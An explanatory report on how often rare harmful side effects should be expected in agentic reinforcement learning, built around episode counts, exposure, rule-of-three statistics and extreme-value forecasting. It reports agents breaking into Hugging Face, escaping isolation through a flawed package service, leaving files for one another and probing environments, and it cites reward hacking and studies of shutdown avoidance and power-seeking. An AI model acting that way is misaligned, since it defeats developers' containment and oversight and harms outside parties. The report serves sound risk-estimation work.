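# Rare harmful actions in large-scale reinforcement learning of AI agents

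## What a training episode is and how many a training run contains

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, search the web or operate a browser. Developers train agents by agentic reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks over many steps and a training program adjusts it towards the actions that earned reward. Reinforcement learning can involve millions of attempts, and some attempts by agents can reach real computer systems. The question is whether developers should expect even a very rare unintended action to occur in that many attempts, and how often.

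The number of harmful actions to expect in a training run depends on how many episodes the run contains and in what share of them the agent can reach systems outside the training environment. Published work gives only partial figures for either.

### One episode, step by step

An episode, or rollout, is one attempt by a model at one task, from the first prompt to the final score. It takes place in an environment, which consists of the task, tools, files, network access and scoring program. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, instead divides these components into a problem, an environment and a verification system, and counts a task as correct only if none of the three has a critical flaw.

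Software repair is a typical case. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training on issues from GitHub, a website where programmers keep code and report faults in it. An automated pipeline takes a snapshot of a code repository, sets up the software needed to run it and packs the result into a container, which keeps its files and programs separate from the rest of the machine. The pipeline succeeded 70% of the time across eight programming languages.

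The episode begins when the harness (the software and instructions around the model) gives the model the text of the issue. The model writes a command, for instance to open a file, and the container runs it and returns the output. The model reads the output and writes its next command. This repeats for many turns, until the model submits its repair or reaches a limit. Unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as specified) then determine the reward, a single number for the whole episode.

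That number reflects only what the scoring program measures. Unit tests check whether the bug is fixed, but not whether the agent sent a request to somebody else's server along the way. A side effect, meaning an unintended action that reaches a system or person outside the environment, does not lower the model's score unless a developer has written a check for it. The score can also be a poor measure of the task itself because of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a review of each new task for "hackability". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI committed to making more use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did.

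The training program needs something to compare a score with, since an easy task yields high scores for mediocre work. Developers commonly have the model attempt each task several times and compare the attempts with one another. A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek-AI employed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each attempt in a group receives an "advantage":

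advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model attempts one task sixteen times, succeeding four times with reward 1 and failing twelve times with reward 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the words and commands in the four successes more probable and those in the twelve failures less probable. If all sixteen attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Tasks therefore need to be hard enough that some attempts fail but easy enough that some succeed. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept only the synthetic general tasks that the model could solve at least once in a hundred tries.

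*ROSE* (2026), a paper on sharing hardware between training and other work, describes environments within a group as having the same initial state. The attempts then diverge because the model draws each action at random from a range of possible ones. This randomness is deliberate, since training needs different attempts to compare, but it also allows improbable actions to occur. Some developers limit it. DeepSeek-AI, for example, combined GRPO with a sampling rule that excludes extremely improbable tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds its text. Even with such a rule, a sequence of individually ordinary tokens can still produce a rare course of action.

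Developers run these attempts in parallel because running them one after another would take far too long. *Let It Flow* (2025), in which a joint team at Alibaba describes training an agent named ROME, reports that the rollout stage accounts for roughly 70% of the total overhead in many systems and may last hundreds of seconds in agentic training. Five hundred attempts of five minutes each would take almost 42 hours in sequence, and they might serve a single update out of thousands. Xiaomi's cluster held over 10,000 pods (units of one or more containers) at once, and Alibaba's platform, ROCK, scales to tens of thousands of simultaneous environments.

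### Training, evaluation and deployment

An agent in a container may be in a training run or an evaluation run, and the two can look the same from inside the container. Developers use the scores from a training run to change the model, and those from an evaluation run only to measure it. Deployment is the use of the model for actual work by customers or the developer's own staff. OpenAI, for example, paused the internal deployment of a new model after incidents on long tasks.

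Training can reinforce a side effect if the episode containing it earns a high reward, so the rate of such actions can change during the run. An evaluation doesn't change the model, but developers sometimes turn off safeguards to test the limits of what the model can do. The August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes cybersecurity evaluations run without the classifiers that restrain models in OpenAI's products. Deployed models also had other safeguards, including system prompts and automatic review of actions. However, deployed agents often work on real files and accounts by design.

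The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it can be to separate training from evaluation. It happened in evaluation runs, but the model mainly responsible had earlier gone through training runs in which agents found unplanned ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Training and evaluation workloads also ran in the same container system. An account of training should therefore discuss the break-in without counting it as a training incident.

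Some agent activity falls outside these categories. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek-AI has several different agents attempt a task before it enters training, and another agent inspects the attempts. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, an agent with a command line and a search tool built practice environments from data it collected from the internet. A count of training episodes would leave out this preparatory work, even though the work also involves tools and, for the agent that built environments, a live internet connection.

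### Counting the episodes in a run

Training proceeds in steps, each of which ends in an update to the model. Where the number of tasks and attempts stays constant, the total follows by multiplication:

episodes = tasks per step × attempts per task × steps

*DeepSeek-R1* reports all three numbers for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek-AI trained by reinforcement learning alone. The run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts at each question, which makes 512 attempts per step and 5,324,800 in all. The paper's batch sizes give the same total. The system generated outputs in batches of 8,192 and split each batch into 16 parts, one for each step, so the run comprised 650 batches, or 5,324,800 outputs.

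This count dates from January 2025 and describes mostly non-agentic work. R1-Zero answered questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic in a single piece of text, with no tools and no actions between question and answer. Its only contact with a running computer was indirect, through a scoring system that could run the programs it wrote against test cases. The 5.3 million attempts show that reinforcement learning reached this volume early, but they are little help in estimating how many opportunities for side effects a current agentic run contains.

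An agentic run with long episodes must also have fewer steps than R1-Zero's 10,400. *RobustRL* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which concerns recovery from machine failures in this kind of training, reports that a step takes minutes or even hours and that a large run lasts several weeks or even months. At an hour per step, 10,400 steps would take 433 days. With fewer steps, an agentic run reaches a total number of attempts comparable to R1-Zero's only if each step contains more attempts.

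Episodes can also be counted by starting from the data. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the numbers of distinct tasks and distinct environment instances from the average number of attempts at each pairing of task and environment. If every task runs in every environment equally often, the product of the three is the total number of episodes. A thousand tasks in ten environments, with 16 attempts at each pairing, make 160,000 episodes. A hundred pairings with 1,600 attempts each would give the same total. The difference matters for studying rare actions because the broader run has many more chances to include a faulty environment, while the narrower one would repeat any fault it had 1,600 times.

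Reports from 2025 and 2026 on agentic training tend to give the number of tasks, environments or machines. The table lists these numbers alongside the R1-Zero figure.

| Source | What the figure counts | Figure | Relation to an episode total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Attempts by R1-Zero, mostly non-agentic | 5,324,800 | Is the total, by multiplication |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Agent tasks: 50,275 search, 24,667 code, 5,908 code interpreter, 4,417 general | 85,267 | Needs the attempts at each task over the run |
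| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Synthetic environments for the general tasks | 1,827 | Measures variety |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Code tasks | Over 100,000 | Needs the attempts at each task over the run |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Pods running at once | Over 10,000 | Measures capacity at one moment |
| *Let It Flow* | Trajectories (records of episodes) used to train ROME | Over 1 million | Covers other training stages besides reinforcement learning |

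The task counts suggest totals in the millions, but only if we assume a number of attempts per task. If each of the 85,267 tasks used to train DeepSeek-V3.2 received sixteen attempts, as each question did in a step of R1-Zero's training, a single pass through them would produce about 1.36 million episodes. R1-Zero is an older model, so the same number may not apply to DeepSeek-V3.2. ROME's million trajectories are no more reliable as an episode count, because the Alibaba team also used trajectories in earlier stages, where a model learns from recorded examples and takes no actions of its own.

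The number of episodes used for updates, even if known exactly, would be lower than the number that ran. Alibaba's system lets agents keep working while the model changes, and it discards trajectories that come from too old a version of the model. In other systems, Chen and colleagues explain, a machine failure can force developers to return to a saved copy of the model and rerun the lost episodes. The agent in an unused episode has still acted on whatever it could reach, so the relevant count for side effects is the number of episodes executed, which none of these reports was meant to provide.

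DeepSeek-AI put its reinforcement learning budget for V3.2 at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. A larger budget does not necessarily mean more episodes, because the extra computing power may go toward longer episodes or a larger model. Late in R1-Zero's training, for example, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 without changing the number of attempts per step.

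Closed laboratories, which keep their leading models' weights private, do not appear to publish totals. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of what developers disclose, gives OpenAI a score of 0 for a related item, its account of how it acquires training data. OpenAI's closest figure comes from the investigation after the Hugging Face break-in, when it examined "millions of model rollouts" from past training and evaluation runs. That figure covers only the rollouts reviewed, which may be a small or large part of what OpenAI has run.

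### Which episodes can reach a real system

Exposure is the share of episodes that can reach a real system, by design or through a flaw. It varies greatly with the kind of environment. Multiplying exposure by the total number of episodes gives the number of episodes in which a side effect is possible.

A sealed environment has no outside connection. In one example from *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the agent must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou within a set of budget rules. It has fourteen functions for looking up information such as hotels, restaurants and transport, and one for submitting the plan. With these functions, it can only read stored information and submit an itinerary, so the worst it can do is submit a bad one. Some of OpenAI's training and evaluation workloads were also meant to have no internet or tool access. That isolation may fail if the agent has a command line, because it may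 find a weakness in the container itself, which the travel planner's functions don't allow.

Many software tasks need more than this because programs depend on packages that other people have written. OpenAI supplied the packages through Artifactory, a storage service it hosted internally, so that containers would not have to contact public sources. Each environment was therefore cut off from the internet but connected to an internal service that many others shared. Artifactory had internet access because it had to fetch the packages. By 26 May 2026, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to send requests to the internet through it. They had also begun to leave files there for one another, which they could do without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given many workloads the same credentials.

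These environments were designed to have no internet exposure. In practice, every container that could use the flaw in Artifactory was exposed, including those whose agents never tried to use it. Exposure through a shared service thus tends to change for many episodes at once, and the developer may not know about it.

Other environments are openly connected to the internet. The search tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2 used live web search services and made up 59% of its agent tasks. Their share of episodes would be the same only if they received as many attempts per task as the rest. Including the code and code-interpreter tasks, whose environments the paper also labels "real", would raise the share of tasks to 95%, but that label refers to the tools and does not establish that the containers had internet access.

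An open connection may also allow only limited actions. A search service accepts a query and returns text, so an agent can do far less damage with it than with a command line that has unrestricted internet access. OpenAI's WebCache, which let some workloads read web content under central rules, fell between the two. A single exposure figure for a run does not show these differences. To be useful, it would need to come with a description of which systems the episodes could reach and what they could do there.

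Developers have practical reasons to limit live connections. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on an agent for long web research tasks, lists changing environments and the cost of interacting with them among the difficulties of training. Changing environments shift the training data and make learning less stable. But an agent meant for web research has to use the live web at some point, so developers also have a reason to make training resemble the job.

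Alibaba's platform, which ran ROME's training and did not prevent a side effect there, applies a separate network policy to each container and routes outbound traffic through a proxy. This lets developers match network access to the task, but a mistake in a policy affects every container that receives it. In a run of five million episodes, an error that covered 1% of them would expose 50,000. After the break-in, OpenAI temporarily blocked all outbound network access from its research containers, and it later removed Artifactory from that environment.

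## The probability argument and the assumptions it needs

In 1989 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller argued that very rare events become common in very large populations. *Law of Truly Large Numbers*, an entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, states their principle as "With a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen". Their example, quoted in *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, supposes that a coincidence happens to one person in a million each day. In a population of 250 million, that makes 250 occurrences a day and close to 100,000 a year.

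The same reasoning applies to training episodes. If one episode in a million produced a side effect, an agentic run with as many episodes as R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would produce about five side effects. But the principle holds only if the sample is "large enough", and the size needed depends on how rare the event is.

### The premises and the formula

The full argument has four premises:

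1. A training run contains N episodes, where N is a very large number.
2. Each episode has a probability p, greater than zero, of producing a side effect of a stated kind.
3. The episodes are independent, so a side effect in one episode does not make a side effect in another more or less likely.
4. N multiplied by p is at least about 3.

If all four premises hold, the run has at least a 95% chance of producing one or more side effects. Without the fourth, the chance could be anything above zero, because p may be so small that the chance stays close to zero even over millions of episodes.

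The formula comes from the chance that nothing happens. One episode passes without a side effect with probability 1 − p. For independent episodes these probabilities multiply, so all N pass without a side effect with probability (1 − p)^N. Therefore:

chance of at least one side effect = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, 1 − p is almost equal to e^(−p), where e is the constant 2.718. This gives a simpler version:

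chance of at least one side effect ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

The product Np is the expected count, the average number of side effects per run over many runs of this kind. Doubling either the number of episodes or the rate doubles the expected count.

The table applies the formula to a run of five million episodes. The last column shows how many episodes it would take for the chance to reach 95%. That number is about 3/p, because e^(−3) is about 0.05.

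| Rate per episode (p) | Expected count in 5 million episodes | Chance of at least one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | About 100% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 5 | 99.3% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.5 | 39% | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.05 | 4.9% | 300 million |

A large number of episodes therefore does not by itself make a side effect certain. Five million episodes give a 95% chance of at least one side effect only if the rate is at least one in 1.7 million episodes. A developer who knows only that the rate is between one in a million and one in a hundred million cannot tell whether to expect several side effects or none.

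The argument also needs evidence about the size of p, because an action can be possible but too unlikely to appear in training. A language model assigns some probability to a vast range of command sequences, even very strange ones, but a sequence with a probability of 10^(−30) would almost certainly never appear in five million episodes. The size of p depends partly on how long an episode lasts. If each action has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of causing a side effect, an episode of 100 actions has about a one-in-a-million chance of causing one.

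The rates also differ between episodes, since some tasks and environments offer more opportunities than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with the same problem for queries to a deployed language model. Each query has its own probability of producing an unwanted output, and the chance of at least one such output from n queries is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

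When all the probabilities are small, the chance of at least one side effect is close to 1 − e^(−S), where S is their sum, so it matters little how S is divided among the episodes. Suppose 5,000 of the five million episodes have a rate of one in a thousand and the rest have a rate of zero. The expected count is 5 and the chance of at least one side effect is 99.3%, the same as if every episode had a rate of one in a million. Unequal rates therefore do not weaken the argument, as long as the run is certain to include the risky episodes.

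### An expected count and a chance per run

An expected count of 5 is an average across runs, so a single run may have more or fewer side effects. If episodes are independent, about one run in 150 would have none, and 98% of runs would have between one and ten. The expected count is more useful for minor side effects whose harms add up, such as unwanted requests to a public website. The chance of at least one matters more for side effects so serious that even one would be too many.

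*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out that methods that optimise expected returns let good episodes offset a bad one, although good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another. The paper accepts a limit on expected cost where only long-run rates matter, but recommends a budget for each episode where the agent must comply every time. Agentic reinforcement learning also usually aims to increase an average reward. Even if a developer penalises side effects, a harmful episode that occurs once in a million attempts contributes very little to that average, so training may not reduce its rate to zero.

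Experiments sometimes report the chance per run, which can make risky actions look much more frequent than they are. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained eight language models on ordinary programming problems. They added background information to the instructions, for example that poor performance might lead the developers to abandon the model. They recorded whether each run included at least one risky action. With background information but no hint about what to do, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, took at least one risky action in 74.4% of runs. The lowest figure among the eight models was 3.3%.

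Risky actions in far fewer than three-quarters of episodes could produce the 74.4%. If every run had the same expected number of risky actions and the episodes were independent, about 1.4 expected actions per run would be enough. That is one in about 7,300 episodes for a run of 10,000, or one in about 73,000 for a run of 100,000. The real counts may have been higher, because some kinds of action appeared in every run, and a score of 100% does not show how often an action occurred. Many of the actions that Zhang and colleagues looked for, such as changing a file of accuracy scores, would count as side effects only if they reached something outside the environment.

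### Exposure, action and harm

The rate per episode combines several probabilities that a developer can estimate and change separately:

rate of side effects = exposure × chance of an unintended action on a real system, given exposure

rate of harmful side effects = rate of side effects × chance that a side effect does harm

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how the factors work. Suppose again that a mistake in a network policy exposes 50,000 of five million episodes. If one in a thousand exposed episodes leads to an unintended action on a real system, the run will produce 50 side effects on average, or one per 100,000 episodes, and at least one side effect is practically certain.

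Suppose that one side effect in 50 does some damage, such as deleting a file that somebody needed. The expected count of damaging side effects is 1, and the chance of at least one is 63%. If one side effect in 10,000 causes a severe harm, such as a long outage at another company, the expected count of severe harms is 0.005 and the chance of at least one is 0.5%. The run would almost certainly produce a side effect but would be very unlikely to cause a severe harm. Evidence that agents often send stray requests therefore cannot show that a disaster is likely, and p must be estimated separately for each level of severity.

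The argument fails if the environment is truly isolated. With zero exposure, p is zero, and so is the chance of a side effect over any number of episodes. DeepSeek-AI's travel-planning environment comes close to this, since planning the trip a billion times would give the agent no more access to outside systems than planning it once.

However, the environment has to be actually isolated, and the containers that could use the flaw in Artifactory were not. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI warned that accidental security gaps often come from human error, or from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks. An environment that is isolated when a long run starts may therefore lose its isolation before the run ends.

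The factors can also affect one another. OpenAI found that agents probed their environments more when the tools or internet access they expected were unavailable or malfunctioning. Blocking a connection reduces exposure but may make an agent more likely to look for another way out. A developer therefore cannot assume that the rate of unintended actions measured in openly connected environments will be the same in restricted ones. The restriction lowers the overall rate only if exposure falls by a larger factor than the agent's tendency to look for a way out rises.

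A larger run can raise the rate p as well as the number of episodes N, although the formula treats them as separate quantities. OpenAI tries to fix faulty training examples, but it says unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and the scale of its runs make it hard to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. If a developer adds tasks faster than people can check them, a larger share of episodes may contain such faults, which would raise p.

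### Episodes that share a cause

The independence assumption is hard to defend for a real training run, because the episodes use almost the same model and the same harness, and many share an environment or network services. When one misconfiguration affects thousands of episodes, side effects cluster. This can greatly reduce the chance of seeing at least one side effect, even if the expected number stays the same.

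If each episode in a run of five million independently has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a side effect, the expected number of side effects is 5 and the chance of at least one is 99.3%. The expected number is also 5 if the run is divided into 1,000 environments of 5,000 episodes each and only flawed environments produce side effects. In this case, each environment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing the flaw, and one episode in a thousand produces a side effect in an environment that has it.

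On average, one of the 1,000 environments has the flaw and produces five side effects, so the expected count is still 5. But there is a 37% chance that no environment has the flaw and no side effects occur, so the chance of at least one side effect falls to about 63%.

The earlier case with 5,000 risky episodes had the same concentration of risk and still gave 99.3%, because those episodes were certain to be in the run. Here it is uncertain whether the run contains any risky episodes, and 5,000 episodes at a time depend on the same uncertain fact.

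For K environments with m episodes each, where q is the chance of a flaw and r is the rate in an environment that has one, the formula is:

chance of at least one side effect = 1 − [1 − q × (1 − (1 − r)^m)]^K

The inner part, 1 − (1 − r)^m, is the chance that a flawed environment produces at least one side effect. The table keeps both q and r at one in a thousand and varies only how the five million episodes are divided.

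| Independent environments | Episodes in each | Expected number with the flaw | Expected side effects in each flawed environment | Chance of at least one in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000,000 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50,000 | 0.1 | 50 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 5 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 10 | 0.5 | 98% |
| 5,000,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.001 | 99.3% |

Every row has an expected count of 5. With 10,000 environments, several almost certainly have the flaw. Each flawed environment has only a 39% chance of producing a side effect, but there are about ten, so the chance that none does is about 2%. Using many different environments makes a side effect nearly certain again because the run has many separate chances to include a flaw.

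More episodes in the same environments do not have this effect. If the run with 1,000 environments grows from five million episodes to 50 million, the expected number of side effects rises from 5 to 50. The chance of at least one rises only from 63.0% to 63.2%, because it cannot exceed the chance that at least one environment has the flaw. If the extra 45 million episodes are instead spread over 9,000 new environments, with 5,000 in each, the chance rises above 99.9%.

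The row with a single environment also applies to a flaw in something that every episode uses, such as a proxy or an internal package store. If that service has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the chance of any side effect cannot exceed 0.1%, however many episodes there are. The expected count is 5, but a run with about 5 side effects is implausible, since 999 runs in 1,000 would have none and the remaining one would have about 5,000.

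The task and environment counts that DeepSeek-AI and Xiaomi published suggest considerable variety. If flaws arose independently in each environment, runs like theirs would resemble the lower rows of the table. But a developer may build thousands of environments with one automated pipeline, and a mistake in the pipeline could put the same flaw in all of them. The formula depends on the number of environments that can fail independently, which may be much smaller than the total.

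Some clusters are too small to change the probability much. In group-based training, perhaps 16 attempts start from the same task and initial state. If each group of 16 were a separate environment in the example above, the run would have 312,500 environments, and the chance of at least one side effect would still be 99.3%.

The model itself is a cause that all episodes share. Suppose that a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to have a side-effect rate of one in 100 million episodes or about two in a million. The chance of at least one side effect in five million episodes is 4.9% at the low rate and almost 100% at the high rate, so the overall chance is about 52%. Putting the average rate, about one in a million, into the formula gives 99.3% instead. Using an average rate makes the chance too high when the uncertainty applies to every episode at once.

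Dependence can also work in the opposite direction after the first side effect, because training may reinforce the action and raise its rate. The total number of side effects then also depends on whether the developer notices and stops the run. Neither the reinforcement nor the developer's response changes the chance that a first side effect will occur.

### What a clean test can show

Since the argument depends on p, a developer might try to measure p with a safety test before a training run. But even if an agent completes 10,000 episodes without a side effect, the true rate may still be above zero.

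Medicine has a standard rule for this problem, which J. A. Hanley and A. Lippman-Hand set out in 1983 in an article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. If none of n patients has a certain complication, we can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain the derivation of this "rule of three". The chance of no events in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

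upper limit on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a test of n cases would show at least one event more than 95% of the time. The 3 here and the 3 in the fourth premise both come from e^(−3) being about 0.05.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The results were still compatible with a rate of such injuries as high as 0.4% in the largest series and 12% in the smallest. They criticise surgeons who recommended a technique on the basis of one such series.

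The clean test of 10,000 episodes rules out side-effect rates above 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, a training run of five million episodes would produce 1,500 side effects. The test cannot rule out any of the four rates in the first table. If the true rate were one in a million, the test would be clean 99% of the time, although a side effect in the training run would be almost certain. At one in 100,000, the training run would produce 50 side effects, but the test would still be clean 90% of the time.

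The upper limit falls only in proportion to the length of the test. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million clean episodes. To limit the chance of any side effect in a run of five million episodes to about 5%, the upper limit has to be one in 100 million, which takes 300 million clean episodes. That test would be 60 times as long as the run, and the agent could cause side effects during the test as well. Jones and colleagues describe a similar gap for deployed language models, which answer billions of queries a day but are usually tested on hundreds or thousands.

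The upper limit is also not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, revisit an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about contrast agents, which make X-ray images clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one had caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent, which is 12 times the old agent's rate. Neither this limit nor the observed rate of zero is a sensible basis for choosing between the agents.

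Winkler and colleagues instead combine the data with a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about the rate before the data were seen. They assume that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one and had a 95% chance of being less than five times as risky. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimated rate is 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.11%.

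The result depends heavily on the prior. If no side effects occur in a test of 10,000 episodes, a prior that treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an estimate of about one in 10,000, or 500 side effects in a run of five million episodes. The Jeffreys prior, also common, gives half that number. Winkler and colleagues object that such priors are unrealistic for rare events because they assign a 50% chance to rates above 50%. They recommend using all the available information and reporting the full range of uncertainty. For a training run, that information could include side effects in earlier runs and the results of security checks.

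Replacing an estimate with an upper limit is not always cautious either. Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three to set an upper limit on the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. A developer who assumed too high a false-alarm rate for a monitor could dismiss a real warning in the same way.

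A developer who splits p into factors may multiply their upper limits, but the product is harder to interpret than a single limit. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism of the rule of three compounds when probabilities are combined. Suppose a developer finds no outside connection in 1,000 randomly chosen environments and no unintended action in 1,000 deliberately connected episodes. Each upper limit is 3 in 1,000, and their product is 9 in a million. But if both rates were at their limits, the chance of finding no events in either test would be only 0.25%. A 95% upper limit for the product of the two rates would be about a quarter of 9 in a million.

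The test episodes also have to resemble the training episodes. If an agent takes 20 actions per episode in the test and 200 in training, it has ten times as many opportunities for a side effect in each training episode. Better isolation or simpler tasks may also make side effects rarer in the test than in training.

Clustering further weakens the evidence from a test that finds no harmful actions. Suppose the 10,000 episodes come from only ten environments, with 1,000 episodes in each. For flaws that affect a whole environment, the sample size is only ten. Even if 1,000 episodes were always enough to reveal a flaw, finding none in ten environments would still leave an upper limit of 26% on the share of environments with flaws. At the rate used in the clustering example, 1,000 episodes would reveal a flaw only 63% of the time. The developer could learn more by checking the network settings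 of every environment than by running more episodes in the same ten, because a check can find an open connection before any agent has used it.

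## Experiments that estimate rare behaviour from small samples

A developer can test thousands of episodes before a training run that will contain millions. By the rule of three, finding no harmful actions in a test of that size does not rule out a rate that would produce many of them during training. Researchers have looked for ways to learn more from the same number of tests. Some measure how likely a model is to misbehave on each query and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries. Others make the behaviour artificially common and then correct their estimates to account for this. Most of these experiments use single answers from chat models, so it is unclear how well the methods would work on agents in training.

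### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, base their forecasts on a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. If 3 of 1,000 answers to the same query contain dangerous instructions, its elicitation probability is about 0.3%. A test that samples one answer per query would probably record a refusal, and so fail to distinguish this query from one that the model always refuses.

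Much of the risk often comes from a few queries, so the method forecasts the highest elicitation probabilities. The riskiest of 100 queries marks roughly the top 1% of all queries, and the riskiest of 100,000 roughly the top 0.001%. If elicitation probability rises in a regular way towards the top, a developer can predict the top 0.001% from a much smaller sample. The forecast has four steps:

1. Sample queries from the distribution expected in use and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
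2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: ln(1/n) = a × score + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume it follows the Gumbel distribution, whose exponential upper tail gives the straight line in step 3. They chose it by analogy with the scaling laws of pre-training, which relate a model's error to the computing power used to train it. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it does not prove that elicitation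 probabilities behave this way. When the team measured these probabilities by repeated sampling, many of the tails were close to straight, but not all.

The paper's illustration uses a test of 1,000 queries, which reveals the top 1% and the top 0.1%, to predict the top 0.001%. The table follows the same steps with invented probabilities. If we write p as 10^(−k), the straight line means that every tenfold increase in queries multiplies k by the same factor. In the table, k falls from 6 to 4 within the test, so the factor is two-thirds.

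| Number of queries | Share of queries at least this risky | k | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 6 | 1 in 1 million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 2.67 | 1 in 464 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 1.78 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |

The riskiest of 100,000 queries would thus have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. If all the queries followed the line, asking each once would give about a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and the riskiest query would account for less than a fifth of that. Jones and colleagues call this overall chance the aggregate risk and found that it can be high even when no single query is very risky.

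The forecast is sensitive to errors in measuring the few queries at the top of the test. If the measured value for the top 0.1% had been about three times lower, at 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about six times lower, at about 1 in 370 instead of 1 in 60.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The experiments covered misuse and misaligned actions. For misuse, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The team usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because it could calculate this from the model's word probabilities without sampling any answers. For misaligned actions, the team generated about 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet roles such as legal or medical assistant. The model then answered multiple-choice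 questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving its own weights elsewhere.

Most forecasts started from 100 to 1,000 queries and predicted the result for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

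| Quantity forecast | Error of the extreme-value method | Error of the comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

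The extreme-value method was better than the bell curve throughout, but some of its errors were large. Its forecasts of the highest misuse probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, or 86% in forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method's estimate was too low in 34% of these forecasts, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Low estimates are more dangerous than high ones because they can lead a developer to believe that an unsafe model is safe.

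An error of 1.3 orders of magnitude is a factor of 20. If a developer forecast an expected count of 5 side effects with an error of that size, the true expected count could be 0.25 or 100. The chance of at least one side effect would be 22% if it were 0.25 and practically 100% if it were 100.

The small error for misaligned answers came from two-option questions, where elicitation probabilities are often not small. The error rose to 0.19 when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative. Jones and colleagues also caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect behaviour on open-ended prompts. The gap between multiple-choice answers and behaviour is wider for side effects, because an agent has to carry out an action through its tools as well as prefer it.

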